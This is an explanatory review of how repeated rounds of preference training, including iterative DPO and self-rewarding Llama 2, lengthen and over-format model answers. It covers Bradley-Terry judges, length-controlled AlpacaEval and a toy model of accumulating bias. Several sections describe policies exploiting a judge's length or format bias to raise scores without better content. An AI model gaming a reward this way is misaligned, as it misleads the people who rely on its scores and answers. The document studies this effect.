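# Growth of Response Length and Formatting over Repeated Rounds of Preference Training

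## How a model is trained in rounds on preferences, and how its style is measured

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like it more likely. Developers often repeat this in rounds. The updated model writes new answers, the judge labels them, and training resumes on the new labels. Anthropic and Meta worked this way on early Claude models and on Llama 2. Repeated rounds tend to make models more helpful, but answers also grow longer and use more bold text and lists, often beyond what their content calls for. A change that accumulates from round to round like this is called drift. Most of the experiments that tracked it date from 2024 and used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they describe much older systems than those in use in 2026.

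### One prompt through one round

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave their models the prompt "Why can I see the moon during the day?" The policy, meaning the model in training, has normally already gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learned to imitate good answers written by people or stronger models. It generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two requests can yield different answers. Suppose one is a short paragraph about the moon's orbit, and the other gives five numbered reasons under bold headings.

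A judge then labels the two answers. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a network that gives an answer a numerical score. The higher-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one, and together with the prompt they form a preference pair. The labels don't record why an answer won. If the five-point answer won, training raises its probability and lowers that of the answer written as a paragraph. Because the same parameters produce every answer the policy gives, its answers to other questions shift too. In the next round, the updated policy answers another batch of prompts.

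Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled more widely in *RLHF Workflow*. In each of three rounds, their policy wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the 16 answers, and the best and worst became the pair. These pairs differ more than two random draws would, in quality and in anything else that affects the reward model's score.

Liu and colleagues printed two answers to the moon question from policies at the end of three rounds. The policy trained without any restraint on length gives six numbered reasons and a summary, then two paragraphs of afterthoughts, five more reasons (several of them repeats), a second summary, a bulleted recap and a conclusion. The policy trained with a length penalty stops after five reasons and a summary. The extra text did not make the long answer more accurate, as it claims that a full moon looks brighter than the sun. The short answer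 is hardly more accurate, since it puts the best daytime viewing near the new moon. The researchers picked these examples, so they illustrate drift but can't be used to measure it.

### Reward models and other judges

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$, the probability that the first beats the second is

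$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives about 55%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible.

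When the reward model labels new answers, though, the probability often goes unused. Liu et al. and Dong et al. always mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so a score difference of 0.2 produces the same kind of pair as a difference of 5.

A language model can also judge answers directly, following instructions in a prompt. In the common formats, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the judge compares two answers or grades one alone, with or without a reference answer to check against. Comparison picks up subtle differences that separate grades miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. A reward model needs only one pass per answer, which is partly why Dong and colleagues used one to rank their 16. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024)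 had the policy judge its own answers. Prompted judges are now used both in preference training and in evaluating finished models, according to *FairJudge* (2026), so a fault such as length bias (a tendency to prefer the longer answer beyond what its content warrants) can affect both a model's training and its test score.

### The DPO loss

Turning labels into a better policy used to take a full reinforcement-learning run. Developers fitted a reward model, then adjusted the policy to earn high scores while charging it for straying from a frozen earlier version, the reference model. The charge was a coefficient, $\beta$, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on preference pairs pursues the same objective. Their starting point is the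 policy that solves the older problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The sign $\propto$ ("proportional to") leaves out a constant for each prompt, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

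$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how many times more likely an answer is under the policy $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all pairs. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both ratios equal 1 and the formula gives every pair even odds. Training then gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly and less weight to pairs it has already separated. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

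The coefficient $\beta$ sets how far the policy moves from the reference model for a given strength of preference. If the true scores of two answers differ by 1, the better one has a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *RLHF Workflow*. Real runs stop after one or two epochs (passes through the data) and may not get that far, but a small $\beta$ still ties the policy only weakly to the reference model.

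### One fixed dataset, or fresh answers each round

In its original form, DPO trains the policy once on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, with the supervised fine-tuned model as reference. The answers in public datasets often come from other models. The pairs also become outdated as the policy changes. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work in which the trained policy's answers were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely under that policy as under the model it started from, so old pairs provide little information about what the policy now writes.

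Iterative DPO avoids this by collecting new pairs from the latest policy in every round. Liu and colleagues also tried training for more epochs on the first round's data, which requires no new pairs. They saw no significant gain after the first epoch, while fresh answers kept raising the win rate. Their first round was in effect one-off DPO, because they took its pairs from Nectar, a public dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. They began sampling from the policy in round two.

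The two recipes use different reference models, which bears on how far the policy drifts. Liu and colleagues used the latest checkpoint as both the starting point and the frozen reference for each round, so the loss penalizes the policy only for how far it moves within that round. Dong and colleagues also continued from the latest checkpoint, but they kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout and trained on the pairs from all rounds so far. They still reported answers significantly longer than the fine-tuned model's, even though a fixed reference should keep the policy closer to that model.

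### Counting length, formatting and hedges

Most papers report length as an average over a set of test prompts, but they use different units. An average of 600 means a longish paragraph in characters and about a page in tokens. The AlpacaEval leaderboard, the usual source of such figures, counts characters, and the strongest models of early 2024 averaged around 2,000. By the usual rule of thumb for English, that is about 500 tokens or 350 words. Other papers count tokens or words, and several mix units. Liu and colleagues penalise length in tokens but print average lengths with no unit. Their figure for GPT-4 Preview, 2,049, matches the leaderboard's, so it must be in characters. Dong and colleagues apply their penalty per character, give the lengths in their training data in tokens, and don't state the unit of their final comparison.

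Even when papers measure length in the same unit, their averages are rarely comparable because the test prompts differ. Liu and colleagues averaged over AlpacaEval's prompts, while Dong and colleagues used Arena-Hard, a harder set. Most runs also cap the number of tokens in an answer. One answer that Liu and colleagues printed from the model after three rounds, a plan for teaching a cat French, is cut off at the cap. Where many answers reach the cap, the average understates the growth in length.

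For formatting, researchers usually report the share of answers that contain bold text or a list. This measure is simple, but once every answer has a bold phrase, it stays at 100% even if later rounds add more bold text. Density, such as the number of bold phrases relative to length, still shows the change. Dong and colleagues gave examples instead of counts. When asked what gremolata is, their one-off DPO model wrote a single paragraph, while their iterative model wrote a numbered list of ingredients, a list of variations, and instructions for mixing and serving. They attributed part of the iterative model's higher win rate to its clearer structure. However, the one-off model was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated rounds.

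Hedging is harder to measure because the count depends on which phrases a researcher lists, such as "it may depend on" or "results can vary". The raw count can also rise because answers get longer, even when the policy hedges no more per sentence. A rate per hundred words avoids this problem.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the length-controlled win rate

These experiments usually measure answer quality, as distinct from length, with AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. The tested model answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with its own baseline answer, seeing the two in random order. GPT-4 Turbo outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average over all instructions is the win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

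This score is easy to inflate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added one sentence to the prompt, asking models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and the baseline model's own win rate swung from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from separate ingredients:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{std}(\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

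The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline. The $\theta$ terms represent general strength, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms set how much that difficulty matters for each model. The middle term models the effect of length. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by the typical spread of such differences, then applies tanh, which flattens out so that extra length adds less and less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the average to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers were equally long.

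| Model (win rates in %) | Concise prompt: raw / length-controlled | Normal prompt: raw / length-controlled | Detailed prompt: raw / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |

The correction removes most of the swing for GPT-4 Turbo but less of it for the others. Claude 2.1 still gains five points from wordier answers. The correction can also change the order of a leaderboard. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained by Snorkel AI with iterative preference learning, which output the best of 16 sampled answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 GPT-4. Its answers were more than twice as long. With length controlled, it scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

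Dubois and colleagues also compared the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models and a p-value of 0.07, the improvement could be due to chance. Deliberate gaming can still raise the corrected win rate somewhat. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 12.2%, even with a safeguard they had added against this trick.

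A length-controlled win rate can overstate the quality of a policy whose answers have all become very long. The regression learns the effect of length from the variation among one model's own answers. If nearly all of them are much longer than the baseline's, the tanh term is close to its maximum for every instruction, and the effect of length becomes hard to separate from the model's general strength. The safeguard then makes the regression attribute wins to the model's strength first and to length second.

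The score still reflects the effect of formatting, except the part that correlates with length. It also reflects the judge's preference for its own outputs and any other faults the judge has. This matters for training in rounds. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that iterative DPO readily exploits a judge's format bias, because changing the layout is easier than improving the content.

Two other benchmarks often appear alongside AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 usually grades the answers from 1 to 10. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which has 500 demanding prompts from Chatbot Arena and a judge that compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4.

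Li and colleagues extended the regression idea to formatting. Their optional style control accounts for answer length and for the density of headers, bold text and lists. Without it, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With it, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the plain version's 41.7. They concluded that nobody can game the controlled score through length or Markdown, the markup that produces headers and bold text, and raising the score that way does look hard. But the version told to use more Markdown scored only 34.9 with the control, so style still affects the score, now by lowering it. It is unclear from these scores whether those answers were worse or the control overcorrected. The control does not cover hedging phrases.

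## Why a slight preference for length can add up over rounds

Even when a judge's preference for long answers is too weak for anyone reading its labels to notice, repeated rounds of training can more than double the length of the policy's answers. The increase depends largely on which model is used as the reference in each round.

### Moving against fixed reference

By the formula that DPO starts from, one ideal round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling. Call the model before the first round $\pi_0$. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. If $\pi_1$ then becomes the reference for the second round, the same factor applies again, and after $T$ rounds

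$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove this for the case where each round reaches its ideal solution. They note that $T$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same result as one round at $\beta/T$, so three rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one at about 0.033. They studied training on answers that a program can check, such as maths solutions, but the algebra is the same wherever $r$ comes from.

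With the reference fixed at $\pi_0$, the ideal result is $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ in every round, which limits how much length can grow. Responses can still get longer from round to round as the policy approaches that result, which may be why Dong and colleagues got longer answers even though they kept the original reference.

Developers have a good reason to move the reference anyway. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong penalty tied to a fixed base model keeps the policy near that model and limits how much it can improve. A weak penalty allows more improvement, but in one constructed example the probability of the best answers collapses and stays low for a long time, even while the average reward rises. Resetting the reference lets the policy move far over many rounds while keeping a strong penalty within each one. Under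 the paper's conditions, the policy then approaches the highest reward available. The theorem takes the reward as given, so if the reward includes a bonus for length, the policy approaches the maximum of the reward with that bonus included.

In DPO the bonus carries over between rounds because, after each reset, the loss no longer penalizes length the policy has already gained. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same effect for noisy labels in general, where a bias that enters one round passes into the next round's objective and may grow there.

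### A toy example

As an invented example, suppose the first model's answers average 400 tokens and their lengths follow a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has a long tail of lengthy answers. The density at length $L$ is then proportional to $L^3 e^{-0.01L}$. Suppose also that the reward rises by 0.0002 per token and depends on nothing else. If one answer is 100 tokens longer than another, its reward is 0.02 higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two.

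With $\beta = 0.1$, one ideal round multiplies the density by $e^{0.002L}$. The result is another gamma distribution with a slower decay, and after $T$ rounds with a moving reference the mean is

$$\text{mean}_T = \frac{4}{0.01 - 0.002\,T}.$$

| Rounds completed | Moving reference (tokens) | Fixed reference (tokens) | Moving reference, bell-curve lengths (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
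| 1 | 500 | 500 | 480 |
| 2 | 667 | 500 | 560 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 640 |

The gains in the second column grow from 100 to 167 to 333 tokens, even though the judge's preference stays the same. Shu and colleagues' analysis explains this by showing that, as the exponent grows, the mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. Here the reward is length times a constant, so the mean length rises faster when lengths vary more. A gamma distribution with shape 4 has a standard deviation of half its mean, so the standard deviation goes from 200 tokens to 250, 333 and 500. Each round makes the answers both longer and more varied in length, which leaves more long answers for the judge to favour in the next round.

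The last column starts with the same mean and spread but assumes a bell curve, whose width doesn't change under this kind of reweighting, so length grows by a steady 80 tokens per round. The moving reference therefore makes the effect of the preference accumulate, and the widening spread makes it accelerate. Whether real answer lengths widen like this would have to be measured.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

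The toy model predicts 2,000 tokens after a fourth round and no finite length after a fifth, because by then the reward for length cancels the decay in the probability of long answers. With a judge five times as biased, the length would stop being finite in the first round, even though that judge would prefer an answer 100 tokens longer only 52.5% of the time. Real judges are often more biased than that, yet the policies trained on their preferences don't write endlessly. Either training stops well short of the optimum the model assumes, or the reward flattens out for very long answers, and probably both happen.

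Training does stop short of its target. Huang and colleagues can guarantee the ideal rate of progress only if every round lands very close to its target, and the permitted error shrinks as the number of rounds grows, because errors compound. Practical recipes don't check whether they meet this condition. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO that resets its reference every round, and they state that the practical version doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees.

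Hard labels have the opposite effect and exaggerate the preference for length. In the toy example, the longer answer should win 50.5% of the time. But if the judge always marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and two answers differ only in length, the longer one wins every time. The exaggeration is smaller in real pairs because other qualities also vary and length decides only the close calls. Tsai and colleagues' recipe drops pairs whose ratings are close, which should remove many of those calls, but then treats the remaining labels as near certain.

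Choosing the best and worst of several answers widens the length gap further. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ranked a policy's answers by the reward that DPO training implies. Before they corrected for length, the winners in the first round averaged 1,031 characters (roughly 250 tokens) longer than the losers. They warn that in iterative training the next round reinforces long winners, so answers keep getting longer.

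A token cap limits this growth. A cap of 1,024 tokens would truncate fewer than 1% of the toy policy's answers before the first round and about 41% after three rounds. A judge that penalizes unfinished answers would then counteract the preference for length, while one that doesn't would let answers keep growing until they reach the cap.

The derivation also assumes that $r$ stays the same across rounds. If the judge changes, the exponent becomes the sum of the rounds' rewards divided by $\beta$. A preference then accumulates only as long as successive judges share it, and a judge that preferred shorter answers would undo some of the earlier growth. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge changes every round because the policy judges its own answers, yet answers more than doubled in length. A biased judge may not be the only cause of growth. Experiments with AIPO, another iterative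 method, suggest that pairs of near-identical answers also contribute.

### Where the preference comes from

Researchers had noticed for years that answers grew longer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure in which a policy trains against a reward model's scores. Most treated this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent progress came from longer answers. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three public preference datasets: WebGPT (questions answered from the web, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels).

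| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of the reward model's score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before preference training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after reinforcement learning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after one round of DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
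| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find how much of the reward gain was unrelated to length, they grouped answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, a larger share of the gain appears unrelated to length, but the answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

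Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Automated judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred answers from an ordinarily trained policy. DPO, which has no separate reward model, lengthened answers on all three datasets in a single round.

The step from the first row to the second matters most for training in rounds. The longer answer won only slightly more often than chance in the WebGPT data, yet the reward model trained on that data gave scores that tracked length closely. Singhal and colleagues followed the model's confidence on each pair during training and found that it learned almost nothing from most pairs. On the minority it scored confidently, it mostly favored the longer answer, including in most of the cases it got wrong. A weak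 preference for length in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model because length is among the easiest patterns to learn.

Preference training doesn't always make answers longer. A reward model trained on harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the best answer, gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and the policy's answers didn't get longer. On Stack, the data was balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap. The policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and judges preferred them to those of the standard run 57% of the time. Balancing the WebGPT data in the same way lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, little better than chance, which suggests that before balancing it had learned hardly anything except length.

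Later work has mostly supported the finding that the labels favor longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preferred answers in Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words, while rejected answers averaged 160. With GPT-4 as the judge in AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) presents evidence of the same tendency in several other datasets. It also cites length growth under rubrics, where a judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight in those rubrics went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them.

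However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) supports the view that length bias is better explained by how desirable an answer is and how much information it packs in than by a spurious correlation. Some recent reward models overcorrect and penalise length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two methods for removing length from a reward model. Each method lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which people wanted a longer answer, so length evidently carries some information about quality.

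### Improvement or exploitation

Responses may grow longer simply because they are improving. A fuller explanation is often better, and a policy that learns to give reasons, cover exceptions or show its working will write more.

The accumulation formula makes room for this. Suppose the reward is the sum of true quality $q$ and a bonus $c$ for each token. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ then makes the mean length rise, per round, at the rate

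$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L, q) + c\,\operatorname{Var}(L)}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the effect shown in the toy example. The first is positive whenever the policy's better answers tend to be longer, and it would lengthen answers even if the judge were perfectly unbiased. You can't separate the two effects using a curve of average length by round.

One of Singhal and colleagues' results is evidence that rewarding length can improve answers by changing more than their length. As a check on their length-only training, they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, those answers were longer than the trained policy's (141 tokens against 118), but judges preferred them to the starting model's only 48% of the time, against 56% for the trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model ruled out padding and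 repetition, which left more descriptive answers as the easiest way to write more. When they removed the penalty, the trained policy's win rate fell to 53%.

The most direct test would have people compare answers of similar length from an early and a late round. If the later answers win, the policy has improved at something other than writing more. A tie is harder to interpret, because matching on length also removes any benefit from useful extra content. Testing whether the extra words help would require people to compare the long answer with a copy that has the additions cut, ideally reading both in full. Singhal and colleagues' length buckets automate the matched comparison, but they are a weaker test because a length-biased reward model supplies the scores. *One Bias After Another* tests judges more cleanly, using a concise correct answer, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one for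 each maths question, so that wordiness varies while correctness stays fixed.

Most studies rely instead on the raw and length-controlled win rates. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) lists both for several methods that start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One of these is General Preference Optimization, an iterative method whose judge scores answers along several dimensions. After three rounds, one run of it had a raw win rate of 48.3% and a controlled one of 37.7%, with answers averaging 2,582 (almost certainly characters, because training capped answers at 512 tokens). SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains once on a fixed dataset, had a lower raw win rate of 40.5% but a higher controlled one of 44.7%, with answers averaging 1,825. Umer and colleagues' own method scored highest on both measures with the shortest answers, averaging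 1,600, so by this judge's scores a policy can improve a good deal without writing more.

The gap between the raw and length-controlled rates mostly reflects whether a policy's answers are longer or shorter than the baseline's. In every row of their results, the raw rate is higher than the length-controlled rate when the answers are longer than about 2,050 characters, roughly the length of the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's, and lower when they are shorter. The length-controlled rate from round to round is more informative than the gap.

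Over three rounds of training by Tsai and colleagues, answers grew longer while the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers regard this as consistent with more informative answers but not as proof, since length control is only a statistical adjustment. GPT-4o also supplied the training labels and the reference answers, so part of the gain could come from the policy learning GPT-4o's preferences. That is at most a partial explanation, because the runs kept 62% and 82% of the gain when a larger Llama or Mistral model did the labelling. All of these were single runs.

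Exploitation can also follow improvement in the same run. *From Lists to Emojis* argues that even a format preference people really hold can cause trouble, because the judge keeps rewarding it in every round. The same reasoning applies to length. People who prefer 190 words to 160 presumably don't prefer 1,900 to 1,600, but a reward model that has learned only that longer is better will keep giving longer responses higher scores.

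## Self-Rewarding Language Models: answers more than double in length

The judge that favors longer answers can be the same model that is being trained. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model grade its own answers, then trained it on the grades. After two rounds, its answers were 2.3 times as long and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had doubled. It is hard to tell how much of the higher win rate came from the longer answers, because the experiment did not separate the two.

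### How the policy graded itself

The starting model, called M1, was Llama 2 fine-tuned on two sets of examples. The first was 3,200 answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people also ranked the answers. The second was 1,630 examples of grading, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. An earlier fine-tuned model wrote the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. If the people who ranked Open Assistant answers favoured longer ones, as Chatbot Arena voters did, M1 would have learned that preference too.

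In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair, and the researchers dropped prompts where all four tied. Because the grades were averaged, one extra point in a single grading was enough to create a pair. M1's grades produced 3,964 pairs, which the researchers used to train M1 into M2 with DPO. M2's grades produced 6,942 pairs for M3. The researchers decided when to stop each round by having Claude 2 compare answers from successive checkpoints, so any preference for length in Claude 2 could also have affected the result.

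The grading prompt awards an answer up to five points. The first three are for being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question and answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a well-organized answer that addresses the question "directly and comprehensively", "even if there is slight room for improvement in clarity, conciseness or focus". Only the fifth, for an expert answer "without extraneous information", requires avoiding padding. An answer can therefore lose two or three points for leaving things out, but should lose at most one for saying too much.

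Suppose a user asks when to plant garlic. "In autumn, a few weeks before the ground freezes" is a complete answer, but a strict grader might withhold the fourth point because it isn't comprehensive, and the fifth as well. A page that also covers soil, spacing and varieties would lose only the fifth point, so it would win 4 to 3.

The rubric's wording alone doesn't prove that the grades favoured length. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same rubric with smaller models and searched for the length penalty that would best even out the lengths of winning and losing answers. The best penalty for this judge was zero. The test is crude because the grades were whole numbers, so even a tiny penalty would decide every tie in favour of the shorter answer. Still, the result makes it less likely that the rubric favoured length than its wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues don't report the lengths of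 the winning and losing answers in their own pairs, which would show whether their judge favoured longer ones.

### Two rounds of growth

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, raw | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
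| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The lengths are presumably in characters, which would put M1 at roughly 190 words per answer and M3 at roughly 450.

The win rates are not adjusted for length, because the length-controlled version came out three months later. Adjusting for length would probably have narrowed the gain, since answers from M1 and M2 were shorter than the baseline's roughly 2,050 characters, while M3's were about a quarter longer.

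The evaluation penalized extra length very little. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo estimate how long the answer to each AlpacaEval instruction should be, and it put 63% at three sentences or fewer and another 33% at one paragraph. M3's average answer is far longer than that, yet its win rate rose steadily across the expected lengths. GPT-4 Turbo, which also judged the benchmark, therefore didn't follow its own length estimates. The baseline answers are long too, which may partly explain this.

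In the toy model of a steady length preference, the reciprocal of the average length falls by the same amount each round. Yuan and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but their figures come close to this pattern. With length in thousands of characters, the reciprocals are 0.92, 0.64 and 0.39, so they fall by about 0.27 and then 0.25. If this trend continued, answers would average more than 7,000 characters after one more round, and the toy model would give no finite length for the round after that.

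Three data points are too few to confirm that growth in answer length is accelerating. The second round also used 75% more preference pairs than the first. Answers grew by 116 characters per thousand pairs in the first round and 144 in the second, so most of the apparent acceleration may just come from extra training.

### Evidence that the answers improved

Yuan and colleagues noted that length may have been "a factor in relative performance". In their limitations section, they add that length is known to correlate with estimated quality and that they hadn't established whether the policy could exploit its own reward. They also acknowledge there that they ran only three iterations, counting the supervised stage as the first, in a single setting. They did offer several pieces of evidence that quality rose.

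The most direct evidence is a human evaluation on 50 test instructions, which compared the answers of M1, M2 and M3 with those of a supervised baseline fine-tuned without the grading examples. Three authors judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided. Later models beat the baseline by wider margins, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. But the judges could still see how long each answer was, and a judge who likes thorough answers would favour M3 for the same reason an automated judge might. The sample is also small, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a win rate near 50%.

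MT-Bench scores rose by 0.47 from M1 to M3. That is probably more than noise, since the supervised baseline and M1 were about evenly matched in direct comparisons and their scores differ by only 0.07. The gain was larger in writing, roleplay, the humanities and similar categories (8.55 to 9.10) than in maths, coding and reasoning (3.83 to 4.17), where a long answer with a wrong result gets little credit. GPT-4 graded these answers with no correction for length.

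The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, but this measures how well the policy grades answers that people wrote for Open Assistant, so it is not direct evidence about the policy's own answers. It also doesn't control for length. If the human rankers leaned towards longer answers, a judge that came to lean the same way would agree with them more often. Most of the improvement in judging came before any preference training, when adding the grading examples to the supervised stage raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

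The policy didn't improve on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy on GSM8K and Natural Questions fell slightly in both rounds, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues regard these results as roughly unchanged and expected no gain, because their training prompts had little to do with such tests. That is reasonable, since a policy can get better at explaining things without getting better at arithmetic. Still, these are the only results in the paper that length could hardly have inflated.

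### The same rubric with a smaller model

A year later, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where they repeated the method as a baseline for their own. They used the same rubric with two versions of Mistral 7B and recorded win rates and answer length after each of three rounds. One version was Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a weaker model they had fine-tuned from the base model.

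| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model: average length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 16.1 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Weaker model: average length | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 6.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

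The instruction-tuned model improved in the first round on both raw and length-controlled win rate. Between the first and third rounds, its answers grew by half, its raw win rate rose by 2.3 points, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7 points. Over all three rounds, its raw win rate rose by 12 points and its length-controlled win rate by half a point. Zhou and colleagues suspect a "false improvement" due to length bias, which seems right for the later rounds.

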